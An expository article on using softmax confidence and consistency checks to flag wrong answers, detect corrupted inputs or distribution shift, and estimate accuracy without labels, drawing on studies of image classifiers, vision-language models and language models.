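Consistency checks also miss mistakes that a network makes every time. In a set of retinal scans, nearly half of the training images showed healthy eyes and only 8% showed drusen, which are deposits under the retina. The test set had equal numbers from each of its four classes. One ResNet-18 recognised only 12% of the drusen images, and its wrong answers on them were as stable as its other answers. Adjusting the logits for the different class frequencies raised average drusen recognition across the networks tested from 14% to 53%, so much of the problem came from the mix of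 classes in the training set.

The inequality is more useful as a threshold. Kalita and Singh measured how far the logits of clean images move under the six changes, then certified any new image whose margin was too large for nearly all such movements to overcome. This requires no labels and only one run of the network per new image. With the risk of a certified answer changing capped at 5%, the method certified 23% of clean images. The network classified 98.9% of these correctly, compared with 82.6% of the rest. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, however, the method certified less than 1%. None of those certified answers changed, so the threshold was so cautious that it was almost useless.

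### What blurring reveals under noise

Under noise, the consistency score beat the logit margin by 0.05 to 0.11 in AUROC. It was about 0.04 worse under blur and did no better than the margin under most weather and digital corruptions. Adding consistency measures to the confidence scores tended to help more on corruptions with greater overconfidence, with a rank correlation of 0.88 across the 19 corruptions.

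Most of the gain under noise came from blurring. A check that used only the slight blur reached an AUROC of 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the margin. Blurring averages neighbouring pixels, which removes some of the noise but leaves larger shapes in place. If the answer changes after blurring, the network was probably responding to the noise. Two noisy images can have identical logits even though one shows a truck and the other only contains noise that resembles a truck's texture. Blurring affects these two images differently, a difference that was missing on clean images.

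To use this in practice, a system has to decide how much weight to give the check. Kalita and Singh fitted that weight on several kinds of labelled data and measured the gain on noisy images:

| Labelled images used to set the weights | Gain in AUROC on noise |
|---|---|
| The same kind of noise | 0.13 |
| Other corruptions, including other kinds of noise | 0.067 |
| Other corruptions, but no noise | 0.002 |
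| Clean images only | 0.009 |

The gain mostly vanishes without labelled examples of similar noise, because clean images and other corruptions provide no evidence that the check is reliable. On clean images the check is redundant, so the fit gives it little weight. Weights learned on the wrong corruptions can even do harm. With weights fitted on the other families, the combination was 0.046 worse on blur than confidence alone.

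The blur check alone has no fitted weights, though, so someone who already knows that a camera produces noisy images could use it without collecting labels. The figure of 0.878 is probably a little optimistic for this purpose, because Kalita and Singh identified blur as the best single check from its results on the same noise. Making the six changes stronger didn't help either. On clean images, the AUROC of the full score fell from 0.903 at the mildest setting to 0.755 at the strongest.

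All of these corruptions are accidental, and inputs that someone has designed to mislead a network can invert the ranking altogether.

### Vision-language models on degraded photographs

Models that answer questions about images in words assign a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) in the answer. If the model always picks the most probable token, each of these probabilities is an MSP over its vocabulary, and their average is a token-probability confidence. The alternative is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number.

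*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* compares the two on 100 photographs of food, each with four possible labels. The models were Qwen2-VL-2B, which has about two billion parameters, and SmolVLM, which is of similar size. The photographs went through six kinds of damage typical of phone cameras, including glare, motion blur and low light, at three severities. These are some of the results for Qwen2-VL-2B:

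| Images | Accuracy | AUROC, token probability | AUROC, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.49 |
| Severe glare | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Moderate low light | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.61 |
| Severe low light | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.68 |

The model's mean stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 however the images were corrupted, so it was nearly useless for ranking answers. Token probability worked much better until severe low light, where accuracy fell by 77 points and mean token confidence fell by only 6. SmolVLM almost never stated a number in the required format. Its token probabilities ranked answers less well, with AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.96, the lowest again in severe low light.

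Many of these AUROCs rest on very few mistakes. With 99% accuracy on 100 clean photographs, the model made only one mistake, so the 0.92 means only that this answer ranked below 92% of the right ones. The study's confidence intervals don't reflect how few mistakes there were. The results for severe glare, with 13 mistakes, and severe low light, with 78, are more informative.

A follow-up by the same researcher, Ferdous (2026), in *Bigger or Cheaper?*, used the same kinds of damage to compare three versions of Qwen2-VL. Two of them were quantized, which means storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 to save memory. The figures are averages over clean images and the 18 kinds of damage:

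| Version | Accuracy | AUROC, token probability | AUROC, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters, 16-bit | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| 2 billion parameters, 4-bit | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 7 billion parameters, 4-bit | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.69 |

Quantizing the small model barely changed its accuracy but made its confidence much worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The larger model ranked them best, even though it was also quantized. Its token probability had an AUROC of 0.89 even in severe low light.

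The small 16-bit model is also an example of how a confidence measure can be well calibrated but rank answers poorly. Its stated confidence had an ECE of only 0.011, compared with 0.053 for token probability, because it was nearly always about 0.9 and the model's accuracy was about 90%. Choosing between the two measures by ECE would therefore favor stated confidence, even though it barely separates right answers from wrong ones.

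The small model's accuracy in severe low light was 0.22 in the first study and 0.60 in the second, even though both used the same model, precision and brightness settings. Differences in scoring may explain some of the gap. In the second study, Ferdous gave credit for correct labels that weren't in the requested format, and says that stricter scoring would understate accuracy. If the first study marked some such answers wrong, it exaggerated both the drop in accuracy and the overconfidence.

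Ferdous also tested the threshold problem directly. For each 4-bit model, a threshold on token probability accepted 90% of the clean answers and then stayed fixed:

| Model | Images | Answers accepted | Accuracy of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | Severe low light | 48% | 0.88 |
| 2 billion | Severe glare | 65% | 0.82 |
| 7 billion | Severe low light | 39% | 1.00 |
| 7 billion | Severe glare | 44% | 1.00 |

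The larger model became less confident on damaged photographs and gave fewer answers, none of them wrong. The smaller model also gave fewer answers, but under glare nearly a fifth of those it gave were wrong. The larger model's threshold looks safe, but 39 answers without a mistake are too few to rule out a true error rate of up to about 7%.

### Language models

Studies of language models also find that MSP can separate right answers from wrong ones while being poorly calibrated, though these studies use ordinary questions instead of corrupted inputs. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, tested 14 chat models on multiple-choice questions and measured the MSP of the answer letter. Most models were overconfident. The AUROC, which measures how well MSP ranks right answers above wrong ones, rose with accuracy, from 0.52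 for Falcon 7B (29% correct) to 0.86 for GPT-4 Turbo (87% correct). Across the models, accuracy had a correlation of 0.83 with AUROC but no clear correlation with calibration error.

Newer studies mostly find that token probability ranks answers better than stated confidence. *The First Token Knows* (2026) measured confidence from the first token of the answer in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. This measure had an average AUROC of 0.820 on factual questions, compared with 0.700 for stated confidence. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports a smaller difference for a Gemma model, with 0.76 for token probability and 0.74 for stated confidence, and the stated values were better calibrated. They also helped predict whether the model would later endorse its own answer, even after controlling for token probability and correctness, so they contain some information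 that token probability does not.

Some of the disagreement between studies comes from how they measure token probabilities. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept each model's answer fixed and changed only the text before it. Across five models and four question sets, token probability had an AUROC of 0.568 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.757 when it followed the full prompt that had produced it. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702, which is higher than token probability with the bare question but lower than with the full prompt.

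Changing the prompt also raised the mean token confidence from 0.149 to 0.732 without changing the answers. A threshold set under one prompt would therefore be meaningless under the other. Kim and Kang recommend measuring confidence and choosing the threshold under the prompt that the system will use.

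## Can the change in confidence reveal that inputs are corrupted?

A change in MSP can reveal corruption, but much more reliably over many inputs than for one. A single low value may only mean that a clean image is hard to classify, and some corruptions barely change the MSP. Over a few hundred inputs, ordinary differences between images average out, so even a small drop in confidence becomes detectable without labels.

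### Flagging one corrupted input

Hendrycks and Gimpel tested two speech recognisers on recordings mixed with eight kinds of background noise, including restaurant chatter, street noise and passing trains. The speakers remained clearly audible. One recogniser was a recurrent network, which processes a recording as a sequence and outputs a string of speech sounds. The other was a fully connected network, which labels one short slice of sound at a time. The AUROC here is the chance that a clean example has a higher MSP than a noisy one:

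| | Recurrent network | Fully connected network |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of noise on errors | More than doubled | Rose from 29.69% to 30.43% |
| AUROC of MSP, across the eight noises | 0.98 to 1.00 | 0.68 to 0.94 |

The MSP is computed from the same logits as the answer, so it changes when corruption disturbs the answer but can miss corruption that doesn't. The noise was still detectable in the fully connected network's input. A small extra network, using the classifier's internal features and a reconstruction of its input, detected the same noises with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00. The only noise in its training examples was artificial white, pink and brown noise.

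The comparison isn't controlled, because the two recognisers also use softmax differently. The recurrent network outputs a "blank" symbol at most moments, with high confidence, and MSP was useful only after Hendrycks and Gimpel left that symbol out. They also don't report a separate error rate for each noise, so we can't check whether the noises that were easiest to detect did the most harm. Even the lowest AUROC, 0.68, is well above guessing, so MSP detects some disturbance that doesn't change the answers.

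Missing a corruption that causes no wrong answers matters to someone looking for a failing microphone, but not to someone who only wants to catch wrong answers. Making a network more robust also makes MSP worse at detecting corruption. The training penalty of Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis encourages a network to give identical outputs for clean and noisy copies of an image. If the network did this for every image, the AUROC would be exactly 0.5.

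MSP can reveal corrupted inputs even when the network is highly confident on them. On images of pure Gaussian noise, Hendrycks and Gimpel measured a mean MSP of 0.91 for their MNIST network and 0.77 for their CIFAR-10 network. The AUROCs were still 0.90 and 0.97, because the values for clean images were mostly even closer to 1. Their CIFAR-100 network also had a mean of 0.77 on noise, but its AUROC was only 0.88, probably because it was less confident on clean images.

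Good detection doesn't imply good classification either. Caprio, Manchingal and Cuzzolin (2025), in *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications*, altered 2,000 MNIST digits in three ways and compared two methods that each combine three networks. Both methods produce a set of possible class probabilities for each image. The uncertainty score is the difference between the highest and lowest entropy in that set, which is a different measure from MSP.

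| Change to the digits | Evidential networks: accuracy | Evidential networks: AUROC | Bayesian networks: accuracy | Bayesian networks: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.479 | 0.934 | 0.903 | 0.788 |
| Moved three pixels to the right | 0.617 | 0.925 | 0.597 | 0.875 |
| Centre covered | 0.748 | 0.814 | 0.715 | 0.756 |

Under noise, the evidential networks misclassified more than half of the digits but were good at detecting the noise. The Bayesian networks still classified most digits correctly but were worse at detecting the noise, which fits the pattern in the speech experiments. The other two rows fit it less well because the evidential networks were both more accurate and better at detection, so the choice of network and score evidently matters too.

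An attacker can raise confidence instead of lowering it. Kalita and Singh altered CIFAR-10 images to fool each network, changing every pixel by at most 2, 4 or 8 steps out of 255. The AUROC of MSP for separating clean images from attacked ones was 0.370, 0.105 and 0.023, respectively. Values below 0.5 mean that the attacked images tended to have higher confidence than the clean ones, so an alarm for unusually low MSP would miss them. An alarm for unusually high MSP would have an AUROC of 0.977 against the strongest attack, but an attacker who knew about it could presumably keep confidence at an ordinary level.

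### Corrupted images and unfamiliar objects

A low MSP can also mean that an image shows something outside the classifier's classes. Fog lowers the MSP of familiar objects, so a threshold that flagged unfamiliar objects in clear weather starts to flag familiar ones. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* corrupted familiar and unfamiliar images in the same way, and the AUROC of MSP for telling them apart fell from 0.869 to 0.728 with ImageNet as the familiar set, and from 0.753 to 0.616 with CIFAR-100.

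Some methods that compare each image with stored features of clean training images failed completely. The AUROC of one of them, ViM, fell from 0.876 to 0.303 on ImageNet. ViM rated corrupted ImageNet photographs as less familiar than equally corrupted photographs from other collections.

The paper's own method, DART, looks in the current images for the difference between the two groups. It keeps two average feature vectors, one for images it classifies as familiar and one for the rest, and scores a new image by its relative distance to each. MSP provides the initial split. As each batch arrives, DART reassigns the images and moves the two averages slightly, so they adjust when the weather changes. It does this at several layers of the network, because noise and blur damage different layers. It occasionally uses MSP to check that the two groups haven't swapped places.

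DART reached an AUROC of 0.891 on corrupted ImageNet and 0.777 on corrupted CIFAR-100. OODD, a rival method that needs more memory and computation, reached 0.836 on CIFAR-100. The main tests of DART used batches with equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images, which favours DART. Very uneven batches can destabilise its averages, although the paper reports that tracking works with only 1% unfamiliar images once the averages have settled. When the unfamiliar images came from all five test collections at once, the AUROC fell to 0.681.

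### Noticing that conditions have changed

A drop in MSP is much easier to detect over a batch of images than in a single image. Suppose MSP has a mean of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.10 on clean images, and a dirty lens lowers the mean to 0.90. For a single image, that drop is only half a standard deviation. The average over 100 clean images has a standard deviation of about 0.01, so the same drop is about five standard deviations.

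Kalita and Singh tested a similar alarm, choosing its threshold on some corruptions and testing it on others. Its balanced accuracy was 0.94 with MSP, 0.91 with the logit margin, and 0.72 with their consistency score. Balanced accuracy averages the share of shifted cases that trigger the alarm and the share of ordinary cases that don't, so guessing gives 0.5.

A balanced accuracy of 0.94 may still be too low for continuous monitoring. If the miss rate and the false alarm rate were both 6%, a system that checked every hour would raise more than one false alarm a day.

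The mean also discards useful information. In the two-class noise model from earlier, the strongest noise raised mean MSP by 0.009 even though accuracy collapsed. With 100 clean and 100 noisy inputs, this difference is about as large as its standard error, so it is too small to detect reliably. The standard deviation hardly changes either. But 84% of the noisy inputs have an MSP above 0.99966, compared with half of the clean ones.

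A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can find such differences. It compares the share of values below each cut-off in two samples and takes the largest gap. The gap at 0.99966 alone is 0.34, and with 100 values in each sample, a gap above about 0.19 is statistically significant at the 5% level. The test responds to any change in the histogram, including the rise and fall in spread caused by MSP's limited range.

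Waiting for a full batch delays the alarm. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart instead updates after every input. If $c_t$ is the MSP of input $t$, $\mu_0$ is the usual mean and $K$ is a small allowance, a chart for falling confidence computes

$$U_t = \max\bigl(0,\; U_{t-1} + \mu_0 - K - c_t\bigr)$$

and raises the alarm when $U_t$ passes a limit. With $\mu_0 = 0.95$ and $K = 0.02$, a clean input lowers the sum by 0.02 on average, and the maximum stops it from falling below zero. If mean MSP drops to 0.88, each input adds 0.05 on average, and the sum passes a limit of 1 after about 20 inputs.

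*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) uses both kinds of test to monitor a language model that chooses between listed options. It tracks the maximum probability, margin and entropy of each decision. It also compares the mix of labels chosen in a 50-item window with the usual mix, which can reveal changes that MSP alone would miss. Simulations set the alarm levels so that at most 5% of streams without a shift raise an alarm. The method needs no examples of the corruption in advance, unlike Kalita and Singh's threshold, which came from known corruptions.

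Detection depends on both the number of inputs and the test used. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) compared monitoring tools on a switch from one collection of remote-sensing images to another. Detection generally improved with more inputs per window, but the Cramér–von Mises test detected the change consistently even with the smallest window. This test adds up squared gaps across the whole distribution, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses only the largest gap.

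Shifts should also be easier to notice when scores vary little under normal conditions. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) provides weak evidence of this from four programs that flag harmful text. Their scores on ordinary text had standard deviations between 0.066 and 0.144, and detecting a shift took longer for the programs with more varied scores (a correlation of 0.97). Four programs is a very small sample, and the pattern reversed for one type of attack. If the overall pattern holds for images, an alarm based on MSP should work faster for a classifier that is nearly always confident on clean images than for one whose confidence varies widely.

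### Estimating accuracy without labels

An alarm only shows that something has changed. To decide whether to switch a classifier off, you would also want to know how accurate it still is. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed a simple estimate called average thresholded confidence. It takes labelled clean images and finds the threshold $t$ for which

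$$\text{share of clean images with MSP above } t \;=\; \text{accuracy on clean images}.$$

The share of new, unlabelled images above the same $t$ is then the estimated accuracy.

Suppose a classifier gets eight of ten clean images right, with these MSP values:

0.99, 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.94, 0.91, 0.85, 0.70, 0.55

A threshold of 0.80 has eight values above it, as required. The two images below it don't have to be the two mistakes, because only the numbers have to match. Later, ten unlabelled images have these values:

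0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.88, 0.79, 0.74, 0.66, 0.58, 0.47

Five of the ten images have an MSP above 0.80, so the estimated accuracy is 50%. Using the mean MSP as the estimate would give 79.5%. Part of the difference is overconfidence already present on the clean images, where mean MSP was 0.884 and accuracy was 80%. Subtracting the drop in mean MSP (0.089) from the clean accuracy corrects for that overconfidence but still gives 71%.

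Garg and colleagues compared several estimates on corrupted images, using DenseNet-121 networks after temperature scaling on clean data. The figures are average errors in percentage points:

| Estimate | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean MSP | 11.9 | 13.1 | 8.5 |
| Clean accuracy minus the drop in mean MSP | 11.1 | 10.1 | 7.9 |
| Reweighted histogram of MSP | 10.2 | 11.5 | 10.1 |
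| Agreement between two networks | 6.6 | 9.9 | 6.3 |
| Average thresholded confidence, using MSP | 4.3 | 4.8 | 2.5 |

Kalita and Singh found a smaller advantage for average thresholded confidence on their own corrupted versions of CIFAR-10. Its mean absolute error was 0.049, compared with 0.091 for mean MSP. Replacing MSP with their consistency score raised the error to 0.124.

The histogram method uses more of the distribution than a single threshold, but it was less accurate. It sorts the clean images into bins by MSP, measures the accuracy in each bin, and averages those accuracies, weighted by how many new images fall in each bin. This works if answers at a given confidence are right as often on the new images as on the clean ones. Corruption usually makes networks overconfident, so answers at the same confidence are right less often, and a detailed histogram doesn't help much. Garg and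 colleagues also found, in a simulation, that the result depended heavily on the number of bins and how they were drawn.

The threshold method isn't guaranteed to be accurate in general either. It assumes that the share of images with confidence below the threshold keeps matching the share of mistakes, and the main evidence for it is that it worked well on these datasets.

### When the distribution of confidence misleads

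The two-class noise model shows how badly both estimates can fail. On clean data, the threshold works out to an MSP of 0.695:

| Change to the inputs | True accuracy | Mean MSP | Average thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.977 | 0.977 | 0.977 |
| Noise, standard deviation 1.5 | 0.748 | 0.963 | 0.956 |
| Noise, standard deviation 5 | 0.579 | 0.986 | 0.984 |
| Divided by four, no noise | 0.977 | 0.849 | 0.882 |
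| Noise up to 1.5, then divided by four | 0.748 | 0.863 | 0.826 |

With noise alone, both estimates miss nearly all of the drop in accuracy, because most of the wrong answers have an MSP well above the threshold. With shrinkage alone, both indicate a drop that hasn't happened. Average thresholded confidence is closer to the true accuracy in every row with a change, but never close enough to rely on. With enough data, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would detect all four changes, including the one that doesn't lower accuracy.

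Garg and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this problem for every kind of shift. A method can work out accuracy on new data only if the clean data and the unlabelled inputs together determine the true class probabilities for those inputs. In the two-class model, the values of $x$ might spread out because of added noise, which gives an accuracy of 0.748, or because the new examples are more varied but the sign of $x$ still always gives the right class, which gives an accuracy of 1. If the overall distribution of $x$ is the same in both cases, the distribution of MSP values is too, so no analysis of the MSP could tell them apart.

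Average thresholded confidence did worst on unseen subtypes. For 17 categories of animals, its error was 4.0 points when the test images showed familiar subtypes, with or without corruption, and 14.5 points when they showed new ones. Much of the difference is probably because, as Su and colleagues found, unseen subtypes lower confidence less than corruption does for the same loss of accuracy.

A change in the mix of classes can also reduce accuracy when nothing is wrong with the images. Kalita and Singh removed 98% of the training images for two CIFAR-10 classes and tested on equal numbers of images from all ten. The network recognised only 9% of images from the rare classes, and overall accuracy fell from 0.863 to 0.749. Correcting for this change is easiest when the new mix is known. On their retinal scans, an estimate of the mix from unlabelled images recovered less than half the improvement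 that the true mix gave.

Getting around these limits requires some correct answers. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) uses a cumulative sum chart that compares each predicted probability with the actual outcome. At each step, the chart adds the logarithm of a ratio, which is the outcome's probability under a chosen form of miscalibration divided by its probability if the forecast were right.

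In simulations with one labelled prediction per step, the chart took 28 steps on average to detect predictions whose log-odds were twice as extreme as they should have been. When the predictions were calibrated, it took more than 200 steps on average to raise a false alarm. The chart needs little labelling relative to the output of a camera that takes thousands of pictures a day. It is less practical when the correct answer takes months to arrive, as with some medical predictions. In those cases, an alarm based on unlabelled confidence values may be the only early warning.
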